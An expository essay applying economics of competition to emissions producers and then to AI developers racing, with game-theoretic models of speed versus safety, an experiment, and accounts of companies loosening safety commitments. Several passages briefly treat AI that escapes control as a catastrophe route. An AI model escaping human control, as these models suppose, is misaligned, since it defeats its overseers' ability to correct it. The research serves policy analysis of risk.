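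The world would have to cut emissions from their 2025 level by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 to follow the lowest path that the UN Environment Programme still considers possible, the Mail & Guardian reported. Countries' pledges, if carried out in full, would cut emissions by 5% to 8% by 2030 and 11% to 15% by 2035. Even on the lowest path, warming would probably peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century. Cheap solar power and batteries came too late to keep warming below 1.5°C, but they make it far less expensive to keep it well below 2.8°C.

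## What happens when the state owns or directs the producer

If private competition were the main reason emissions stayed high, state-owned or state-directed producers should have done better. These producers supply most of the world's fossil fuel, and whole economies once ran without private competition.

### State-owned fossil-fuel companies

The Carbon Majors database attributes CO2 to the companies that extract fossil fuels or make cement, not to the countries where people burn the fuel. According to Carbon Majors' *Methodology*, researchers multiply each company's output by a standard emission factor. A barrel of oil counts as 371 kg of CO2, and a tonne of thermal coal as about 2.1 tonnes. Burning the fuel produces nearly 90% of the emissions, and most of the rest comes from leaks, flaring and the companies' own fuel use. A company counts as state-owned if a government controls more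 than half its shares.

Thirty-two companies accounted for over half of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels and cement in 2024, according to InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, published in January 2026. The five largest state-owned companies (Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom) accounted for 18% of the total, and the five largest investor-owned companies for 5.5%.

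| Type of producer | Share of global CO2 from fossil fuels and cement, 2024 | Share since 1750 |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 53.4% | 31.0% |
| Nation-states (national totals not split by company) | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Investor-owned companies | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| Producers outside the database | 20.3% | 30.1% |

Earth.Org's *32 Fossil Fuel Companies Responsible for Half of Global CO2 Emissions* (2026) puts the state-controlled share at 57%, apparently by combining state-owned companies with nation-state producers. Sixteen of the 20 largest emitters were state-owned companies, and combining the categories adds a seventeenth, China's cement industry. The other three were ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell.

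In its 2023 update, Carbon Majors also shifted emissions from its nation-state category to its state-owned company category by splitting the national coal totals of China, Russia and four other countries among individual companies. The combined state total is therefore a better guide than either category alone. Since 1750, state-controlled producers in the database have accounted for nearly twice as much CO2 as investor-owned companies.

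These shares are large partly because many oil-rich countries nationalised their reserves, and private companies and households burn much of what state companies sell, so the shares don't prove that state companies behave worse. Recent changes are more informative. Most state-owned companies (54%) increased their emissions in 2024, while most investor-owned companies (57%) reduced theirs. From 2015 to 2022, emissions from coal produced by investor-owned companies fell by 28%, while those from coal produced by state-owned companies rose by 29%, according to InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* (2024). World coal use grew by almost 8%, so the decline at investor-owned companies did not reduce the total.

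American coal companies lost much of their business to cheap gas, so private owners didn't necessarily retreat out of concern for the climate. State direction doesn't always lead to more coal, either. Coal-fired generation fell in both China and India in 2025, the first simultaneous decline since the 1970s, according to Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions*.

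A government that owns an oil company can order it to produce less without passing a law or overcoming a lobby. But the company is often the government's main source of revenue, as IISD's *The USD 1.2 Trillion Problem* points out. State-owned energy companies in the G20 put about 81% of their 2024 capital spending into fossil fuels, compared with just under half of energy investment worldwide. Many of these companies are oil companies, so we would expect some of that difference even if they were privately owned.

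State companies also oppose climate rules about as often as private ones do. InfluenceMap grades companies' lobbying from A+ to F. Five of the nine large investor-owned producers it graded received a D or worse, as did five of the seven large state-owned ones. The state companies were less active, perhaps because a government-owned company has less need to lobby the government in public.

Governments that control fossil-fuel producers can oppose a common rule directly. At the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels. The governments that controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters opposed it, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. These governments included Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and Iran. The plan failed because these summits make decisions by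 consensus.

COP31 ended a year later without a joint declaration, the first such failure since 2009. More than 130 countries had wanted the text to reaffirm the shift away from fossil fuels, according to Hindustan Times' *No deal*. Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026) reports that Russia ruled out any mention of fossil fuels. Governments of countries with private oil companies haven't always helped either. Gilliver's *‘Wrong side of history’* notes that the United States, home of ExxonMobil and Chevron, sent no representative to COP30.

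### Centrally planned economies

The Soviet Union and its allies went further and replaced most private competition with central planning. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Greening of the USSR*, their leaders reasoned that profit-seeking companies would overexploit nature, so their own environment couldn't be worse than the West's.

State-run economies in the Soviet bloc did severe environmental damage. Hill (1992), in *Environmental Problems Under Socialism*, reports that Czechoslovakia used about three times as much energy per unit of output as the average Western country. Soviet planners diverted two rivers to grow cotton, and the Aral Sea lost two-thirds of its water in about 30 years. Its fishing industry, which had employed 60,000 people, disappeared.

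Hill attributes this to bad incentives and bad information. Managers had to meet output targets and gained little by saving energy or preventing damage. Soviet chemical plants released fluorine, a harmful pollutant, although engineers had shown that the plants could capture and sell it at a profit. When the authorities fined a factory for pollution, its manager could sometimes add the fine to the budget request. A Pigouvian tax would have failed too, because a charge changes behaviour only if the person deciding loses money by paying it. Bulgarian farmers knew which factories were contaminating their irrigation water, but they had no property rights to defend in court.

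Hill wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute's journal and took some of the examples from news reports. But other research also found that planned economies wasted a great deal of energy. Poland's energy use per unit of output fell by 11% between 1988 and 1990 as the government freed prices. Despite the waste in planned economies, Eastern Europeans emitted about 40% less CO2 per person than North Americans, who were much richer and consumed more. The planned economies were dictatorships, so we can't use their record to separate the effects of planning from those of censorship and the lack of free elections.

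### Fossil-fuel subsidies

Governments in market economies also encourage people to burn fossil fuels. The IMF's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies* puts explicit subsidies, which include payments and price controls that keep fuel prices below cost, at $0.73 trillion worldwide in 2024. That is about $19 per tonne of fossil CO2, roughly three times the average carbon price of the early 2020s, though many governments also tax petrol.

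The IMF adds $6.7 trillion of implicit subsidies, mostly the cost of air pollution and warming that fuel users don't pay. This second figure measures missing taxes, not public spending, so it is wrong to quote the total as money that governments hand to oil companies. According to *Underpriced, Overused, and Fueling Inequality* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), charging the full cost of fuel would cut CO2 emissions by 46% but would be politically difficult.

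About 85% of explicit subsidies go to consumers. They are a poor way to help people in need, because the poorest fifth of households receive only 8 cents of each dollar. But cutting them is politically risky, because drivers notice the price of petrol every week and can vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that governments tend to abandon promised reforms when energy prices jump, and then struggle to remove the new subsidies. UN News (2026) reported that, after the Iran war raised oil prices, the UN Development Programme projected subsidies of $1.1 trillion for 2026, about $410 billion more than in 2025.

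### The public-choice argument

Public-choice economists expect governments to behave like this. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock assumed that people pursue their own interests in politics much as they do in markets. A politician needs votes and campaign money, and an official may want a larger budget or a quiet life. Comparing a real market with an ideal government is therefore a mistake. By Olson's logic, organised producers will often have more influence than the scattered public.

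George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes. For example, the board that regulated American airlines had not admitted any new major carriers since 1938. On this view, lobbying is a failure of government, because companies can buy only the favours that officials have the power to grant, and every new power gives them more to buy. Opponents of AI regulation make a similar argument.

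Tullock later modelled the competition for such favours. In his model, a company's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on lobbying. If n companies compete for a favour worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n². Ten companies competing for a licence worth $100 million would spend $9 million each, or $90 million in total. Doubling the licence's value would double their spending. Real companies spend far less than the model predicts, as they did when lobbying on Waxman-Markey.

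In 1975 Buchanan and Tullock also explained why polluters might prefer direct limits to a tax. A limit on each firm's output can raise prices much as a cartel would, while a tax takes money from the firms. Free permits can appeal to polluters for a similar reason.

The public-choice argument is persuasive about subsidies, free permits and shields from liability. It is weaker against rules that limit a harm, because much of the fossil-fuel industry's lobbying aimed to stop the government from acting. If the government had no power over CO2, oil companies would have little to lobby about, but they could emit as much as they liked.

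### Nuclear power

Regulation can also increase the harm it is supposed to reduce, and nuclear power may be an example. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions and 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971.

American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Safety rules were multiplying, and some changed during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. A large reactor generates nearly 8 million megawatt-hours a year, and producing that much electricity from coal would release about 8 million tonnes of CO2. Coal also kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does, even counting the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. But the public would blame a nuclear regulator for a reactor accident, not for deaths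 from the coal plant that ran in the reactor's place. A regulator who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be too strict.

Regulation was only part of the problem for American nuclear power. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules could have added to those soft costs, but they explained only part of a later increase in the cost of containment buildings. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also led utilities to cancel plants. The government also helped the industry, including through a 1957 law that limits operators' liability for accidents.

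This history fits Stigler's theory only partly. Until 1975 one federal agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics accused it of favouring the industry. If the industry had kept control of its regulator, we would expect rules that cost less to comply with. The broader claim that officials respond to their own incentives fits the history better.

Elected politicians can also make this mistake. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power, at a cost of about $12 billion a year, largely from deaths due to air pollution. After the 1973 oil crisis, France's state-owned electricity company built most of the country's 58 reactors within two decades, and nuclear power still supplies about two-thirds of French electricity.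 The government wanted to depend less on imported oil, so the state monopoly cut emissions for reasons unrelated to the climate, as fracking companies did in the United States.

### Ownership and rivalry

State ownership does not remove competition. Saudi Aramco sells oil in the same world market as ExxonMobil, and spending money to clean up its production would not raise the price it receives per barrel. Governments also compete with one another for industry and military power, which was one reason Soviet planners put heavy industry first. The record of state producers is therefore good evidence that private ownership isn't the main cause of the harm, but weaker evidence about the role of competition. Soviet factories did, however, pollute heavily without competing for customers.

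The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), a group of governments that restrict oil output to raise its price, offers a more direct test of rivalry. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) compares actual oil production with a model of a perfectly competitive market, using data on costs and capacity at almost every oil field in the world. Weaker competition had two opposite effects on emissions. Higher prices led people to burn less oil, but some production moved from OPEC's cheap fields to others whose oil takes more energy to extract and refine. The first effect was much larger. On balance, market power prevented about 67.7 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions between 1970 and 2021, or 1.3 billion tonnes a year.

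Some of that benefit may be temporary, because oil left in the ground can still be sold later, and expensive oil can encourage people to burn coal. The comparison also includes the effects of taxes, subsidies and other distortions, so OPEC may not have caused all of the reduction. *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?* found a similar pattern in an American electricity market in 1999. Companies with market power cut their emissions by about 20% relative to others, though changes in costs explained about two-thirds of the fall.

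So less competition can reduce a shared harm, but a cartel restricts output only as far as its profits require. OPEC's members had no reason to cut production to a level that was safe for the climate.

Democracies have sometimes done better by imposing a common rule on private competitors. American regulators began cutting the lead in petrol in the 1970s, despite objections from the companies that made the additive, and lead levels in American children's blood have since fallen by more than 90%. In Upper Silesia, an industrial region of communist Poland, children had five times as much lead in their blood as children in Western European cities. Lead poisoned the voters' own children, and removing it brought benefits within years. But many of the people whom CO2 will harm live in other countries or haven't been born, so they can't vote where the emissions occur.

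## How a race among AI developers trades safety for speed

AI developers compete partly to be first, and a developer that spends a month on safety work can lose its lead. Economists have modelled this race. Their models can show how a profit-seeking company would respond to a given danger and how its rivals would change that response. The models assume the level of danger, so they can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is.

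### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began the formal study of AI races. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

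Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The teams keep cutting until these effects balance, at

s = μ/(en)

where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. The "enmity" e is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

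If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous. Halving the enmity, e, eliminates the risk with two teams but reduces it only to 60% with five.

Knowing more about the competition can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams learn how capable each of them is, because a leader with a close rival can't take many precautions without falling behind. Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

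### Racing towards an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe. Competition had a better effect in Tsoy's model of chatbot errors, where a safer product won customers, but in this model the reward goes to the firm that finishes first.

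Once there are enough firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. To show how this can happen, the table gives one firm's expected payoff in an example with two firms and invented numbers. AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rival, while a catastrophe lowers both firms' payoffs by 100, whoever causes it. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

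| Chance that AGI causes a catastrophe | Firm's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Hold back | 0 | −40 |
| 40% | Race | 20 | −10 |
| 55% | Hold back | 0 | −55 |
| 55% | Race | −10 | −32.5 |

When the risk is 55%, a firm that builds AGI alone has an expected loss of 10, so it would prefer that nobody built it. But if its rival will race anyway, holding back leaves the firm with the same risk of catastrophe and no chance of the prize, so racing reduces its expected loss from 55 to 32.5. In a summary of the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda also explains that firms race "because other firms are racing" and that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model and calls the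 conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

The two levels of risk in the table require different remedies. At 40%, the firms face a collective-action problem known as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back, so the agreement would need penalties. At 55%, neither firm wants to be the only one racing, so both will hold back if each is confident that the other will. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

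*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates that one game turns into the other when the probability of catastrophe reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. This threshold is 50% if W and D are equal, as in the table, but only 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The essay concludes that an agreement to stop is more feasible than most people assume. That conclusion is more convincing for governments, or for executives who fear for their own families, than for a company that cares only about profit, because its D may be no larger than its W.

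Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the best policy depends on how many firms there are. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously can lead its rivals to slow down too, and a cautious public project might have the same effect. Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone relieves the pressure on each of them.

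### How much the race speeds things up

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why developers go faster than they would under a common rule. The first is the contest, the part of competition that rewards being first. The second is the hazard externality, the share of the catastrophe risk from one developer's speed that falls on others. If one of three equal developers causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything, but the developer that caused it counted only its own third of the loss when it chose its speed.

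The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its AI more capable, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. The danger rises as AI becomes more capable and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to AI that is already dangerous.

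A developer accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by enough. (A total hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H).) Under a common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff, the required reduction is simply the monthly discount rate, r. For a developer in a race, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan sets r at 0.25%, N at 3, κ at 0.075 and π at one-half. The common rule therefore accepts a month's delay that cuts the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing developer requires about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. The contest accounts for 7.5 of those points. With this κ, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are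 level.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest between developers accounts for 91% of that reduction if we remove it first, but only 39% if we first remove the hazard externality, which is the danger each developer ignores. The average is 65%. The order matters because each cause makes the other worse. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger is three times as willing to take risks for a given improvement in its odds of winning.

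The common rule in this comparison is extreme. It puts only 0.06% of computing power into capability research, which is close to stopping, and few governments would accept its delay of more than four years. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. However, the common rule serves only the developers' interests, leaving out the benefits of AI to customers and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

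### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumes the 75% rather than estimating it. He took it, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range. At 25%, the lower figure he considers, a common rule reduces the probability to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the more important cause.

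Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. This required a strong contest because nothing else in the model could explain such a fast race. The result therefore shows only that if AI is this dangerous and developers still go this fast, the hazard externality and ordinary impatience can't fully explain their speed.

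No value of κ fits if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. In the second case, impatience and the hazard externality would push developers past 50% without any contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that report median estimates of 5% to 10%, which should be lower than his figure because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. But someone who thinks the danger is around 10% can't use this model to blame the contest. Developers would still be going too fast, but mainly because they ignore most of the harm.

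In Gan's baseline model, two developers would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five would spend 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% chance. These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't add danger by itself. If each new developer does bring its own hazard, having more developers can lead each one to slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

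### One developer's restraint, open research and audits

Gan finds that if only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point reduction would be remarkable for one company, though it is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. But by Gan's formulas, the company's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after accounting for its better odds of survival.

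In Gan's model, a small act of restraint by one developer leads its rivals to slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of their business. Otherwise, they speed up. The encouraging result about commitment from Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors may therefore not hold in every market.

If all developers published their capability research immediately, they would choose the common rule's pace without being forced to. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's work would also advance every rival's model, so a developer deciding whether to speed up would weigh the whole industry's danger against its progress. In practice, companies release findings late and keep some secret, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. Gan's hazard also covers only AI that escapes control and leaves out criminals and terrorists, who could use published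 research too.

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Audits might still lead companies to do more safety research. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Developers would offset some of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the probability to 4.1%. The model doesn't account for how well the audits would work, so an audit that caught a dangerous AI system before release could reduce the risk by more than the model predicts.

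### Releasing a product too early or too late

A company also has to decide when to release a finished product that might be unsafe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, begin with a monopolist. If the product is safe, the company earns a profit, B, and consumers gain a benefit, C, beyond what they pay. If it is unsafe, it does damage D, and the company pays only its liability, L. The monopolist will choose the best time for society if

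(D − L)/L = C/B

A company has the right incentives when uncompensated harm divided by liability equals consumer benefit divided by profit. Suppose a safe product would earn the company $1 billion and give consumers another $3 billion in benefit. The company receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it should also pay for a quarter of any damage. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would be too cautious and might withhold a product that was worth the risk.

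Competition can undermine even well-designed liability rules. Suppose two companies have built similar products, and there is a 20% chance that both are unsafe. Each company can release its product now or spend a year on tests that are certain to reveal any danger. A safe product earns $100 million a year across the whole market, and an unsafe one costs $450 million in liability. Releasing now loses an average of $10 million in the first year (80% of $100 million, minus 20% of $450 million). The companies would make more money in total if both waited.

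But suppose the company that releases first would keep 80% of the customers after its rival arrived, instead of half. If the product is safe, that is worth an extra $30 million in the second year, or $24 million on average. This outweighs the $10 million loss, so each company releases early. Since both do, neither gains an advantage, and each ends up $5 million worse off than if both had waited.

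The outcome depends on how many customers the first company to release would keep. If it would keep only 60%, the advantage is worth $8 million. That is too little to justify releasing alone, but enough to justify releasing if the other company does, because the two would then split the early loss. Both may wait, or both may release because each fears the other will. If the first company would keep only 55%, both wait.

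Companies can also wait longer than is best for their joint profit. When their products rely on similar technology, each company can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe. If internal tests are unreliable, each may prefer to free-ride by letting its rival release first. Choi and colleagues find three regimes, depending on how likely a product is to be unsafe. At lower risk, companies release too early. At higher risk, one or both hold back, although releasing both products would earn more in total. At still higher risk, both wait, as they would if they coordinated. If the possible harm to the public is large, a delay that lowers joint profit may still be better for society.

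In the model, a company can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, which ends the harm. This fits a faulty medical chatbot better than an AI system that has escaped control or whose weights are public. If nobody could undo a release, it would be a much worse way to find out whether the product was safe.

### When rivals can hold each other back

The developers in Gan's model choose one pace and keep to it, but real companies can watch their competitors and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' maximum speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race, or they can advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

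A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, and if both pace themselves, at g(α − β). The simplest case has a constant risk of disaster, λ, whenever AI is ahead of safety. Pacing then pays only if the risk it avoids is at least as large as the growth it gives up:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

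Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 60% a year, β is 40% and g is one-half. The threshold is then 10% a year. Below it, no agreement to keep pace with safety can last, because either firm would do better by racing. Between 10% and 30%, firms may either hold back or race, depending on what they expect of each other. The upper limit is (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. Above that limit, an all-out race can't last, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

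In this example, firms stop racing when the danger is extreme but not when it is moderate. A 5% annual risk of disaster is too low to stop them, yet it amounts to a 39% chance over ten years. If the firms also counted the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at lower levels of risk.

Each firm holds back as long as the other does, under the threat that the other will race forever if it doesn't. The threat works only if a firm learns soon enough that its rival has started racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. If the firms in the example discount profits at 30% a year and the risk is 20% a year, the paper's formula implies that restraint holds with a delay of up to about 2.9 years. If the risk is 12% a year, the longest delay is only about six months.

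Openness about capabilities therefore helps in this later model, whereas it increased the danger in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. The teams in that model chose only once, so learning that a rival was close could only make them cut precautions. Firms that compete repeatedly can use the same information to check that a rival is keeping its word. Frontier developers compete repeatedly, so the later model probably fits them better, but it has only two firms, and with five, each would have to watch four others.

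### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

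A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants often chose unsafe development even though, at the 90% maximum, two players who always did so could expect about 7 points each in a race of average length, compared with about 59 each for two who always chose safe development.

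Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants behaved about equally unsafely whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a participant had played safe and the two players were level, the odds that the participant would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the other player had just done so.

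Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the main analysis, if both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result barely reached statistical significance, and only when the researchers controlled for each player's first move. If the player had just chosen unsafe development, a larger lead was estimated to increase the odds of choosing it again.

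Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the harm that one developer's risk-taking can do to others. The experiment best supports the claim that one player's risk-taking encourages the other's, even when each bears the consequences of their own risks. Executives with lawyers, boards and billions of dollars at stake may behave differently from paid volunteers in a short game.

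### What would reverse the results

The pessimistic results depend on a prize for being first. In Gan's baseline, halving the effect of a head start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect a substantial prize in AI. Early users supply data that improves the product, customers find it inconvenient to switch, and a developer with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. They also cite research suggesting that the data advantage may be small if rivals can get similar data or if more data soon stops helping. Being first is also worth much less if customers can easily switch to a better model released six months later.

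The models also assume that safety work slows developers down. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams take full precautions once skipping them gives too little advantage. With two teams and maximum enmity, this happens when μ reaches 2. Some safety work may even help a developer compete, such as making coding assistants do what the programmer asked. But if delay produces no safety knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow development.

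The last main assumption is that everyone shares the catastrophe. If the harm fell only on the company that caused it, the hazard externality would disappear. Liability can move incentives partly in that direction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability could deter even existential risks, because the same alignment failures cause both small and large disasters. A company that fears paying for the small ones has a reason to fix the underlying problem.

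The payoff table assumed that the danger comes only from the winner, so a firm that joined the race added nothing to the risk. If instead each firm's AI has its own 55% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is about 80% when both race. Each firm's expected payoff is then about −70, compared with −55 for a firm that holds back while its rival races. Under this assumption, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. A developer who says that someone else will build the technology anyway is assuming that one more builder adds little danger.

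These models generally assume that companies know how large the risk is. A company that wrongly believes the risk is small will race even when a better-informed one would hold back. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, a true risk of 35% a year would be high enough to rule out an all-out race between well-informed companies, but if both believed the risk was 5%, they would race.

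## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

The race models predict that developers will cut precautions when they fear falling behind, but the models differ on whether one company's restraint spreads to others. The companies' conduct in 2025 and 2026 partly tests these predictions, though much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to disclose and want to look careful. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing severe AI risks. Most of these commitments are voluntary, so a company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient.

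### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*,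 executives could make such an adjustment against the advice of the company's internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee.

Such a clause has a reasonable argument behind it, which is that a company's safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has released a model without any. Suppose the rival's model gives terrorists a 1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. If a second company drops its safeguards too, the chance might rise only to 1.1%, because most of the terrorists already use the first model. But every other company can make the same argument, so the least careful one ends up setting the standard. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival helps only a little if the rival has no safeguards at all. The argument is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse, because each new model that escapes control is an additional danger.

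Anthropic has gone further and withdrawn a commitment. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, and to define the safeguards for each level of risk before building models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in October 2024 and that its current policy described the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. The original promise also covered detailed tests for early warning signs, which the newer policy lacked.

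In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

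This is the clearest case of a developer naming its rivals as a reason for loosening a safety commitment. Anthropic's other reasons were that tests of dangerous capabilities often produced ambiguous results, that the US government had turned against regulation, and that some of the security measures it had planned would be very hard for one company to achieve without government help. A company might also prefer blaming its rivals to admitting that a promise had become too expensive.

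### Spending on safety

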